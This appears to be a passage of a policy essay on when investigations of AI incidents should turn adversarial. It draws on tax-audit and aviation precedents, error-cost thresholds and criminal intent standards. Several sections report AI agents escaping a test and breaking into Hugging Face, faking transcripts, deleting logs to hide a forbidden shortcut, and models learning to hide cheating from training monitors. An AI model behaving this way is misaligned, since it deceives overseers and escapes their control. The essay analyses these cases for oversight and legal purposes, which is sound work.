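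Greve had said that he left out only the income that customers had already reported to the IRS on a standard form. The examiner asked several of them and learned that they had filed no such forms, so she referred the case. Greve eventually pleaded guilty to filing a false return.

During a long wait of this kind, a civil examiner may in effect be gathering evidence for a prosecution. A memorandum by IRS lawyers says courts generally agree that civil agents who continue after finding firm indications become an arm of the criminal side. But in Greve's case the court of appeals held that continuing past that point does not by itself make the evidence inadmissible, and that the defendant has to show deceit that amounts to a threat or a promise.

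The Fifth Circuit's *Tweel, Nicholas J. v. U.S* (1977) shows that a true answer can be deceitful. Nicholas Tweel's accountant asked the examiner whether a special agent was involved in the audit, clearly to find out whether it was criminal. The examiner truthfully said no, but did not add that he was there at the request of the Justice Department's organised crime section. The accountant handed over records, the examiner microfilmed them, and a jury convicted Tweel of tax evasion and other offences. The appeals court held that the examiner had deliberately deceived the accountant, which made Tweel's consent invalid. It ordered a hearing at which the government would have to prove which of its evidence did not come from the microfilmed records, with a new trial if any of it did.

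The IRS manual now reflects this line of cases. Examiners may decline to say whether they are considering a criminal referral, but they may not give a false or deceitful answer. The constitutional rule binds the government, so it would not apply to a private group such as METR. It could well apply to a government AI investigator who was working at a prosecutor's request and assured engineers, truthfully, that no prosecutor was on the team.

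| | US air accidents: preservation | US air accidents: loss of priority | EU air accidents | US tax audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact to find | Intentional criminal act | Intentional criminal act | Unlawful interference, as national law defines it | Deliberate acts to deceive the tax agency |
| Standard | Suspicion that it may have caused the accident | Circumstances "reasonably indicate" that it may have | Knowledge or suspicion | Firm indications |
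| Decider | A federal law enforcement agency | The Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman | The investigator-in-charge | The examiner, with three approvals; then the criminal investigators |
| Consequence | The board helps preserve evidence | The FBI takes priority; the board may continue | The authorities receive information; the safety investigation may continue | The audit stops while the criminal investigators decide |
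| Way back | None needed | None in the statute | None | The audit resumes if they decline |

These rules mostly require stronger evidence for more serious consequences. Suspicion is enough to preserve evidence or inform the police, but stopping an audit requires firm indications. The exception is the transfer of priority to the FBI, which is a serious consequence but has a fairly low standard of evidence.

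### A threshold from the costs of error

The strength of evidence required should depend on the consequences of acting on it, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that somebody acted with intent. Let C be the harm from changing to an adversarial investigation when nobody did, and B the harm from failing to change when somebody did. Both harms are measured relative to the right decision in the same case, so a correct decision counts as zero.

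Changing does harm only if the suspicion is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Carrying on does harm only if the suspicion is right, so its expected cost is pB. The two are equal when pB = (1 − p)C, and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = C / (B + C)

Above p*, changing does less expected harm than not changing. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either. The formula is ordinary decision theory, and it fits familiar legal standards fairly well. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If his maxim is read as a ratio of harms, C is ten times B and the threshold for conviction is about 91%.

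A preservation order, by contrast, should have a low threshold. Keeping logs uses some storage and causes some inconvenience, while losing them may end the case. If losing them is 19 times as bad as keeping them needlessly, then C = 1, B = 19 and the threshold is 5%.

A full change, with subpoenas, searches and witnesses who have become suspects, does much more harm when it is a mistake. If treating an honest company as a suspect does as much harm as leaving a dishonest one to answer friendly questions, then C = B and the threshold is 50%. Nobody appears to have measured either harm for an AI incident, so these figures are illustrations. The two thresholds should still be far apart even if the estimates are quite wrong. If losing the logs were only nine times as bad as keeping them, the threshold for preservation would be 10%.

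An inquiry therefore needs more than one trigger. An investigator who used a single threshold of 50% would let evidence disappear in cases that are 30% likely to be deliberate, while a single threshold of 5% would mean subpoenaing many honest people.

### Deleted logs as evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of serious AI incidents involve deliberate wrongdoing, and that investigators find deleted logs in 60% of the deliberate cases and 5% of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 incidents, 20 are deliberate, and 12 of those have deleted logs. The other 980 are innocent, and 49 of those have deleted logs. So 12 of the 61 incidents with deleted logs are deliberate, which means that finding deleted logs raises the probability of intent from 2% to about 20%.

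The probability that the case is deliberate is only 20% because innocent cases are 49 times as common to begin with, while deleted logs are just twelve times as common among deliberate cases as among innocent ones. At 20%, the investigator should secure all remaining records and keep asking questions in the same way as before.

A second, independent sign of the same strength would appear in about 7.2 of the 12 deliberate cases and about 2.5 of the 49 innocent ones. This raises the probability that a case is deliberate to about 75%, which is enough for a full change when C = B.

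The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 0.5% of incidents are deliberate, deleted logs raise the probability to about 6%. If 10% are, the same logs raise it to about 57%, which would justify a full change without a second sign. No one has a reliable figure for AI incidents, so two reasonable investigators could disagree about what to do next given the same deleted logs.

The rate of innocent deletion matters as much. OpenAI's responders wiped and reinstalled compromised machines in July, as responders to an intrusion often do. If such emergency work destroys logs in 30% of innocent cases instead of 5%, deleted logs imply only about a 4% chance of intent. That is below even the 5% threshold for preservation, although logs are plainly at risk in such an incident. This is a good reason to order preservation as soon as a serious incident occurs, without waiting for suspicion.

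### Two signs from the same logs

The step from 20% to 75% assumed that the two signs were independent, meaning that in an innocent case, deleting the logs does not make the second sign more likely.

Suppose the second sign is a gap in the history of monitoring alerts, and the alerts were stored in the missing logs. Whatever removed the logs also removed the alerts, whether an expired retention period, a rebuilt server or a guilty employee. The gap is then certain to appear in both kinds of case, so it adds no information and the probability stays at 20%.

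Often the overlap is only partial. If the gap appears in 90% of the deliberate cases with deleted logs and in 60% of the innocent ones, the probability of deliberate conduct rises to about 27%. An investigator who treated the gap as independent evidence would put it at 75% and change the inquiry without enough evidence to justify it.

This mistake is easy to make in AI incidents because much of the evidence is on a few connected systems. OpenAI's agents could edit their own message board, and they faked some of their transcripts. Two contradictions in such records may both result from one agent's experiment.

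A better second sign comes from a source the suspected party does not control. Greve's customers were such a source, because changing his own bank records could not change what they had filed. After an AI incident, the equivalent might be the victim's server logs or a cloud provider's billing data. A preserved conversation between employees on an unrelated system would also help.

### TWA Flight 800

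On 17 July 1996 a TWA jumbo jet exploded off Long Island shortly after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. The FBI investigated for 16 months and found no evidence of a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash* (1997). The NTSB, which had been investigating in parallel, then took sole responsibility (Lopez, 1997). It concluded that the centre fuel tank had exploded. The board later rejected a petition to reconsider, according to AVweb's *NTSB*.

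The FBI understandably joined the investigation of TWA Flight 800. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000), the record of a 1999 hearing, includes a statement by Senator Strom Thurmond about the mood at the time. Bombs had hit the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, and Ramzi Yousef was on trial for conspiring to destroy American airliners. The aircraft had come down for no apparent reason, and most of it lay on the sea floor.

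If investigators had put the chance of sabotage at 40% that July, their estimate would have been far above the threshold for preservation but below 50%. Yet terrorists who have destroyed one airliner may destroy another, which makes missing them more harmful. If B was twice C, the threshold for a full change was 33%, so it was defensible for the FBI to lead.

The FBI's investigation was harder to defend by the autumn. Michael Marx, a former metallurgist at the safety board, told the hearing that most of the wreckage had reached the hangar by about September to November 1996. It showed no damage from a bomb or a missile, and he thought it unreasonable to keep pursuing those theories. If a bomb would have left recognisable damage nine times out of ten, the lack of any lowers a 40% suspicion to about 6%. The evidence was less clear at the time, because laboratory tests had also found traces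 of explosives on a few pieces, for which investigators later suggested innocent sources. Still, a 6% suspicion justifies little more than guarding the wreckage, and the FBI continued its investigation for another year.

The hearing record gives some idea of what C consisted of. Marx said that the FBI banned the board's cameras from the hangar, so its staff had to rely on an FBI photographer and could not take the pictures away. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the hearing, accused the FBI of trying to suppress a January 1997 report in which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms blamed a mechanical failure. He said the FBI feared that the report would help the defence if the case came to trial. The FBI produced an unsigned draft letter as evidence that it had sent the report to the safety board, but the board had no record of receiving it.

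Grassley was a fierce critic, and the FBI disagreed with him. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case* quotes Lewis Schiliro, who headed the bureau's New York office, calling the investigation "one of the most thorough and finest" in the FBI's history. The same article suggests that the damage was limited. The safety board had never stopped its own work, so it was able to recommend design changes to the aircraft in mid-December 1996, nearly a year before the criminal inquiry ended.

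The inquiry had no set way to return to a safety review. The FBI alone decided when to end its investigation, and the statute that Congress passed four years after the crash did not change that. A regular review like the IRS's 60-day discussions would have required someone to restate the probability of sabotage in the autumn of 1996, when the wreckage was there to examine.

### EgyptAir Flight 990

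EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. This time the evidence increasingly pointed to a deliberate act. The relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft began to dive, and the voice recorder captured him repeating an Arabic phrase that means roughly "I rely on God".

In mid-November the safety board was preparing to hand the lead to the FBI, but it kept the lead after Egypt objected. Its chairman, Jim Hall, was still issuing updates on the investigation in late March 2000, according to a list of NTSB announcements. In its final report, in 2002, the board attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs but did not determine the reason for them. Egypt's aviation authority rejected this and blamed a mechanical fault in the controls of the elevators,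 the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down.

Many people who read the board's evidence would put the probability of a deliberate act above 50%, which is enough to justify an FBI takeover if C = B. In this case, though, B was unusually small because the only suspect was dead, nothing pointed to an accomplice, and investigators had already recovered the recorders. C was unusually large because the board needed Egypt's co-operation to learn about the airline and its crew. If C was three times B, the threshold was 75%, so someone who thought a deliberate act 65% likely would still have been right to leave the safety board in charge.

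The drawback was that nobody ever established why the man acted as he did. A full criminal inquiry, with more power over witnesses, might have come closer to an answer. But the board was able to identify which actions brought the aircraft down without settling that question.

The American trigger dates from the following year, and its wording fits this case badly. "Reasonably indicate" is a test of how likely a crime is, regardless of what the FBI would gain by taking the lead. An Attorney General applying the words literally to EgyptAir 990 would probably have had to hand over the investigation, even though nobody was left to prosecute.

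### Lost candour as part of the cost

The largest item in C may be what witnesses stop telling investigators. The Senate Commerce Committee's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000), its report on the bill that created the American trigger, says that safety investigators had been unable to interview transport operators as criminal and civil litigation increased. Courts had also issued orders that stopped the board from testing critical components. The committee names three investigations that criminal inquiries had affected, into the ValuJet crash, the crash of a Fine Air cargo jet and an accident at a level crossing in Indiana. It does not count the lost interviews or separate criminal from civil cases, so the report is evidence that investigators lose testimony but does not show how much.

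Lost candour enters the formula twice. Honest witnesses go quiet when an inquiry turns adversarial, whether or not the suspicion is correct, so the loss both increases the harm of changing wrongly (C) and reduces the benefit of changing rightly (B). If B and C are both 4 before accounting for candour, and the loss of candour is worth 1, then C becomes 5 and B becomes 3, which raises the threshold from 50% to 62.5%. Adding the loss to C alone would give 56%.

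With a loss of 2, the threshold is 75%, and even two independent signs of the strength used above would fall just short.

The trigger also affects witnesses in the many inquiries where it is never used. An engineer who knows that a weak suspicion can turn a safety interview adversarial will be guarded from the first question. A decision-maker who weighs each case separately will miss this effect, because witnesses are already guarded by then. Whoever drafts the trigger should therefore set the threshold for a full switch to adversarial investigation somewhat higher than any single case seems to require. The threshold for preserving evidence can stay low, because an order to keep logs gives an honest engineer little reason to stop talking.

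An inquiry could try to avoid the loss by turning adversarial in secret. The IRS does something similar when it suspends an audit without giving the reason, but the examiner then stops asking questions. In Tweel's case, the problem was that friendly interviews continued under a hidden adversarial purpose. If an inquiry did the same and it became known, later witnesses would have good reason to stay silent.

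### Whether penalties teach models to hide

People who fear punishment hide things, and Hochberg (2026) argues in *Fixed or just hidden?* that AI models can learn to do the same. He considers a developer who catches a model cheating and responds by penalising, in training, every instance that a monitor detects. He treats the penalty as a form of natural selection, because behaviour that the monitor misses keeps its reward and training makes rewarded behaviour more common.

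In his mathematical model, cheating earns a reward of 1, which the penalty cancels if the monitor detects the cheating. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with probability d₂. Whether or not it is detected, cheating also reduces the net reward by k, and concealing it takes off a further c. The average net reward is therefore 1 − d₁ − k for open cheating and 1 − d₂ − c − k for concealed cheating. Concealment is the better option whenever it lowers the chance of detection by more than c, that is, whenever d₁ − d₂ > c.

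When a task cannot be solved honestly, a model that doesn't cheat can only give up or report the problem, and neither earns anything unless the developer rewards it. Concealed cheating therefore persists on these tasks unless d₂, the share of it that the monitor catches, exceeds 1 − c − k. If concealment offsets a tenth of the reward and cheating offsets a twentieth, the monitor would have to catch more than 85% of well-hidden cheating to stop it. When a model is confident that it can solve a task, the same penalty can restore honest work.

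The July intrusion involved both apparently impossible tasks and faked records, but Hochberg says it does not establish that training against a monitor had taught the models involved to conceal. He does cite an experiment with two models in which the second policed the cheating of the first. After long training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. Because training against a monitor could teach concealment, OpenAI leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitor flags a sample.

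His own data partly contradict this. He reanalysed 266 published training runs in which developers had penalised signs of deception to varying degrees, and looked for models that passed a visible coding test but failed hidden ones. Large gaps between visible and hidden test results appeared in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty and 13 of 90 with the heaviest penalty. He concludes that these runs do not show that penalties increased concealment, and that his formal conditions have not yet been tested in language model training.

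The argument does not carry over directly to inquiries. Making an investigation adversarial does not change a model's weights. The danger arises if the developer later trains the model against whatever the investigators detected, so this risk should add to C only where the change is likely to lead to such training. Hochberg proposes two safer remedies. The developer can repair the test so that cheating earns no reward, or reward the model for reporting honestly that a task is impossible. In many of his simulations, however, even the reward for reporting failed unless it came before the penalty.

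His reasoning may apply more directly to the people who run AI companies. If a published trigger depends on deleted logs, a careful wrongdoer will edit the logs instead of deleting them, or hold the important conversation by telephone. If the share of deliberate cases with deleted logs fell from 60% to 10%, while the share of innocent cases with them stayed at 5%, finding deleted logs would raise a 2% suspicion to only about 4%. For models, Hochberg proposes keeping one monitor out of training, so that nothing can adapt to it, and comparing its results with those of the monitor used in training. Investigators can similarly publish the standard of evidence and the consequences but keep some of their checks secret.

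## Intent in developers, their staff and users

An investigator needs to know what counts as intent before deciding whether somebody meant an AI incident to happen. American criminal law has a standard answer in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many states have copied in part. It recognises four guilty states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, one of the enacted versions, lists the same four but uses "intentionally" instead of "purposely".

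### One release, four states of mind

Suppose an engineer releases an agent to tidy a company's databases, and it deletes customers' records. Before the release, a colleague had sent a warning that it would do this. The engineer's actions could look much the same from outside, whatever the engineer knew or intended.

| Grade | The code's test, applied to a result | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | Wants the records gone, perhaps because they reveal an earlier mistake |
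| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Has no interest in the records, but saw the agent delete some in every trial |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | Reads the warning, thinks it may well be right, and releases the agent to meet a deadline |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and missing it is a gross departure from reasonable care | Never opens the warning, though anyone in the job should have |

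The code applies these tests separately to each element of an offence. All four engineers released the agent on purpose, but only the first deleted records on purpose. Recklessness also requires that the risk be "unjustifiable". If the agent was the only tool that could stop an attack under way, releasing it might have been justified despite the warning, in which case the third engineer would not be reckless.

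An inquiry should clearly turn adversarial when someone acted purposely or knowingly, but not when they were only negligent. An engineer who deleted records on purpose is unlikely to help investigators prevent the next deletion. Many serious accidents involve somebody who missed something they should have noticed, so using negligence as a trigger would make a large share of safety investigations adversarial. When someone fails to read a warning, the remedy is often a better way of delivering warnings.

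Recklessness is the difficult grade of intent because it differs from negligence mainly in whether the engineer took in the warning. A log may show that somebody opened the message, but the engineer is usually the best witness to what they made of it. If admitting "I read it and thought we'd be fine" turns the inquiry adversarial, the next engineer will claim never to have read the warning. But if recklessness is never a trigger, a company that takes reckless risks with other people's data may do it again. A defensible compromise would count recklessness only when it is flagrant and documents or other witnesses establish it, so that nobody triggers the change by answering candidly. No existing regime appears to work exactly this way.

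### Intentional crimes and obvious risks

The American air-accident trigger requires an "intentional criminal act". In the model code, "intentionally" means purposely. Under that definition, only the first engineer's act would qualify, and only if deleting the records was a crime. The transport statute does not adopt the code's definitions, so a court might also include the second engineer, but including the third would require a very strained reading of the statute.

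European aviation has a wider rule in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the safety reports that pilots, mechanics and controllers file. States must not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law takes precedence. Nobody may use a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against the people who filed it or are named in it, and employers may not penalise them for what it contains.

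Article 16(10) removes all this protection in two situations. One is "wilful misconduct", which the regulation does not define. Road-haulage law uses the same phrase, and *The CMR Convention*, a guide by the law firm DWF, applies it to anyone who knows that something is misconduct and recklessly persists in it. If a court adopted that reading in an aviation case, the third engineer could lose protection by knowingly breaking a release rule.

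The other situation is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The conduct must also cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety. The text does not expressly require that the person noticed the risk, whereas German haulage law requires the carrier to be aware that damage is likely, according to DWF's *Gross negligence under the CMR*. Under the aviation wording, investigators could perhaps rely on how plain the warning was, without arguing about what the engineer was thinking. One unopened message would hardly be enough, but routinely releasing agents without looking at any warnings might be.

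Article 16(10) also has a milder effect than a handover to the FBI, since it removes one person's protection and leaves the safety work with the body already doing it. The regulation even lets member states drop the exceptions and protect everyone.

### Who draws the line

The British psychologist James Reason popularised the substitution test for separating blameworthy acts from ordinary mistakes. In the version set out in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), an investigator considers whether someone with similar training and the same information at the time would have done the same thing. If they probably would have, punishing the individual achieves little, because the next person in the job will repeat the mistake. The European definition of a "just culture" similarly protects people's decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training".

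Investigators could easily apply this test to the advice of 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue. They could show the same alert to engineers at other companies, without revealing the outcome, and ask what they would have done. If most would have let the run continue, the fault is probably in the training or the procedures. Colleagues from the same team would be worse judges, partly because of loyalty and partly because they may have learned to ignore the same alerts.

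Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist and former airline pilot, objects to the search for a better line between gross negligence and lesser fault. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argues that people decide to call an act "gross negligence" rather than discover that property in it. They usually know how badly the act turned out, and often have a stake in the decision. Dekker is concerned with who has the authority to draw the line and whether the people subject to it trust them.

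In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although it had disabled the car's factory emergency braking, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment (Voss, 2026, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*). Another decision-maker might have divided criminal responsibility between the company and the driver differently.

Dekker is right that somebody has to interpret any definition, but a decision-maker with no definition has even more room to favour one side. The European regulation tries to provide both a definition and somebody to apply it. Each organisation writes its own just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and a national body oversees them and hears complaints. Criminal courts remain free to apply their own standard. An AI developer writing such rules might itself be the party most in need of investigation,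 which is a reason to give the decision to somebody who works neither for the developer nor for the prosecutor who would take over the case.

### What a company can know

Sometimes no employee is guilty because each had only some of the relevant information. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that. The bank had a duty to report the withdrawals and did not. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

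This collective-knowledge doctrine could apply to an AI company where one engineer knows that an agent can get online, another that its safeguards are off, and a third that an alert has sounded. But combining what employees know does not by itself establish a guilty purpose. The bank also had to act wilfully, which the jury could infer from flagrant indifference to its duties. Another appeals court, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), refused to let jurors find guilty knowledge by combining facts that separate employees held innocently. For an inquiry, scattered knowledge is weak evidence against anybody. It mostly shows a failure to share information, which safety investigators are good at tracing.

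Wilful blindness is more damning because it can count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that the manufacturer was wilfully blind. Its test requires that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Model Penal Code requires only that the person be aware of the high probability and not actually believe the fact is false.

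A manager who hears that agents can probably escape a test environment and cancels the check that would confirm it could meet the Supreme Court's standard, but one who merely never ordered the check would not. Deliberate avoidance tends to leave evidence, such as the cancelled check or an instruction to keep a subject out of email, so investigators can look for it before working out anyone's motives.

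A company can also drift into danger without anyone choosing to accept the risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI companies an idea from research on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen the space shuttle's rubber seals erode on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The people who authorised *Challenger*'s final launch sincerely believed it was safe. The paper contrasts this with the "amoral calculator", who weighs the danger against the profit and goes ahead.

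They trace the drift to production pressure, false assurance from past success, divisions that keep warnings from decision-makers, and weakening outside oversight. They find all four at the leading AI companies. But their three historical cases are all disasters, and they accept that such cases cannot show how often drift leads to disaster.

The substitution test fails under normalised deviance because everyone in the organisation would have made the same decision. Normalised deviance also makes repeated incidents hard to interpret. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Those incidents could mean that the company knew the danger and carried on, or that each harmless incident made the next look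 routine. A document in which somebody estimated the risk and accepted it would favour the first explanation. Without one, an investigator may find no culprit, and would do better to ask why the incidents stopped seeming alarming.

### Users and outsiders

Intent is easiest to establish in a user who tells an agent to commit a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) treats the prompt as the criminal act and finds the user liable because the user also intends the crime. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports a case, described to a Senate hearing by Kurt Gaudette of the industrial-security firm Dragos, in which a model guided an attacker into a water utility's control network, with more than 2,800 attempted credential attacks. An inquiry into such an event should turn adversarial towards the attacker. The developer may still be mainly a witness, and its engineers can keep explaining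 to safety investigators why the safeguards let the requests through.

An outsider can also plant instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The user's own request may be innocent, in which case the intent belongs to a stranger whom nobody can identify. Site owners already write text for AI agents. Willison (2026) reproduces a harmless note in a Hugging Face security file that tells them where to find a public benchmark, with "no need to hack us". After an incident, investigators may find in the logs that an agent read a planted text shortly before it changed course. Rerunning the agent without the text would better test whether the text was the cause.

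A developer also has a reason to blame an incident on text planted by an adversary, because the voluntary federal practices exclude adversary-directed events from their definition of a control incident. Investigators should check who could have planted the text, including the developer's own staff and the user.

Some users do not foresee what an agent will do. For example, a user asks an agent to cut storage costs, and it deletes the only backups. As *Operational Agency* (2026) argues, an autonomous agent obscures what the person intended by putting a decision-making process that cannot itself be culpable between the person and the act. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests looking at how the user set the agent up. If the system offered a meaningful chance to review its actions and the user knowingly chose autonomous mode, that choice was "a user-authorized relaxation of control". Accepting less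 supervision does not show that the user was aware of a risk to the backups, which recklessness requires.

### Does American hacking law reach the developer?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal hacking statute. Whether it covers a developer whose agent breaks into another company without being told to, as happened in July 2026, depends on which level of intent the statute requires for each element of the offense.

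Section 1030(a)(5)(B) punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to clients, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a prosecutor could call a company reckless for disregarding a known risk if it switched off a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit vulnerabilities and left it a link to the outside world.

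The difficulty is that the section covers reckless damage only when the access was intentional. Voss, a software developer, points out that every relevant version of the offence requires intentional access and concludes that "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone," which is right on the wording alone.

Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents, but neither covers a developer that did not intend its system to access other people's computers. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the OpenAI case differs, since Morris's program was also an experiment that escaped. Morris meant his program to enter other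 people's machines, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents contained. In the second precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker had deliberately sent vehicles the software update that allegedly damaged them.

There are two other ways to supply the missing intent. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* suggests that the models were trying to get into Hugging Face on purpose, and that this may be all the statute requires. Even if a model can have a purpose, the law would still need a way to attribute it to a defendant. Employers are liable for what their staff do at work, but Voss cites law professor Gabriel Weil's reply that a model is not an employee. Above the Law also doubts that the test was criminally reckless, comparing it to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, which is not a crime.

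Foresight is more promising. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer interviewed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance. Voss adds that OpenAI researchers co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, published in May. In the paper's tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 flags, but 90 of them did not count because it had exploited a vulnerability other than the assigned one. OpenAI's usual filters blocked every attempted exploit when they were turned on.

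This is good evidence that OpenAI could foresee agents straying within a test, but weaker evidence that anyone foresaw a break-in elsewhere, because the company was relying on containment. Knowing that a break-in will happen eventually is also different from knowing that today's test will cause one. A construction firm may be practically certain that somebody will get hurt over a hundred projects, but it does not knowingly injure a worker each time it starts a project. Repetition is therefore better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, and the requirement of intentional access still has to be met.

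Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only afterwards. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, including "employing AI agents" to take data for unlawful ends. However, the order sets enforcement priorities and cannot remove an element of the offence.

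On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in a related case, Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops for customers on Amazon's site. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the customer was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes the court as calling the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court left open whether a developer with more control over an agent might itself gain access. An internal test has no customer, so the developer is most likely to be the "user". The ruling makes it harder to blame the agent and easier to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, but it does not establish that the access was intentional.

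The better reading of the CFAA is that it does not cover a break-in that an AI agent commits without being asked, at least while the developer is sincerely trying to prevent one. A company that had seen its agents escape through the same security flaw several times and left it unfixed would have a much weaker defence. No court has decided the question for an AI developer.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Murphy would change the statute to make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for agents' hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). According to 葉, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, two grades below knowledge. Developers now test their leading models for hacking ability,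 so most could hardly deny knowing, and cases would depend on whether the precautions were reasonable. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, would go further and make developers strictly liable, with no guilty state of mind required (testimony reported in Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

Civil law already requires less proof of intent. California's suit alleges a public nuisance and misleading statements about testing, and neither claim requires proof that OpenAI meant to hack anybody. Even if the Senate bill passed, a trigger that requires an "intentional criminal act" would miss most such cases, because a negligent crime is not intentional.

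## Intent in the model

When an AI agent breaks into somebody's computer without being told to, people may say that the model meant to do it. They could mean that the model has a mind, with beliefs and wishes of its own. They could mean only that its behaviour is organised towards an outcome, so that it tries another route when one fails and stops once it has the result. Or they could mean that the model deserves blame, as an employee would for knowingly breaking a rule.

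A chess program illustrates how different these claims are. Its moves are organised towards checkmate, and its opponents have to plan for that, but hardly anyone thinks it longs to win or deserves blame for winning.

A trigger for adversarial investigation needs only the claim that the model's behaviour is organised towards a goal. Investigators must decide whether they can keep treating the model's logs and explanations as ordinary technical data. If a model's behaviour is organised towards passing a test, and an accurate log would make it fail, the log may be false, as parts of some transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion were. That risk is the same whether or not the model has an inner life or can sensibly be blamed.

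### Would it have acted otherwise?

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a precise test in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if, with that outcome secured anyway, some other action would have served the agent at least as well. If U is the value the agent expects, a the action it took and a′ an alternative, the condition is:

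U(a) ≤ U(a′, with the outcome secured)

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues build on this in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). They ask whether the agent would have behaved differently if something else had guaranteed the outcome, and apply the idea to language models.

Suppose an agent deletes a large log file. This frees disk space that the agent needs to finish its job, and it also destroys the only record of a forbidden shortcut. Suppose also that finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent and deleting the file is worth -1.

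If the agent's only goal is to finish, deleting the file is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the disk had already had room, leaving the file would have been worth 10, so the agent would not have deleted it. The agent therefore intended to free the space. If the file had already been unreadable but the disk was still full, leaving it would have been worth 0 and the agent would still have deleted it, so losing the record was a side effect.

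An agent that has plenty of space, but would lose its score if a reviewer read the file, gives the opposite results. Investigators can tell the two apart by rerunning the task with one fact changed:

| The agent's reason for deleting | Rerun with room on the disk | Rerun with the file already unreadable | Rerun with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the space | Leaves the file | Deletes it | Leaves the file |
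| Wants the record gone | Deletes it | Leaves the file | Leaves the file |
| Both, each worth 10 | Deletes it | Deletes it | Leaves the file |

An investigator who changed one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that an agent with both reasons intended neither outcome. Deleting the file is worth 19 to this agent. Securing one outcome makes leaving the file worth only 10, so the agent still deletes it in both single-change reruns. When both outcomes are secured, leaving the file is worth 20 and the agent stops deleting it. The formal definition covers this case by allowing several outcomes to be secured together.

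Real models do not come with a table of values, and the same model can act differently on the same task. In practice, therefore, "would have acted otherwise" means that the model does something more or less often over many reruns. The model also has to take the changed fact into account, which is a serious difficulty.

### Doing without intent

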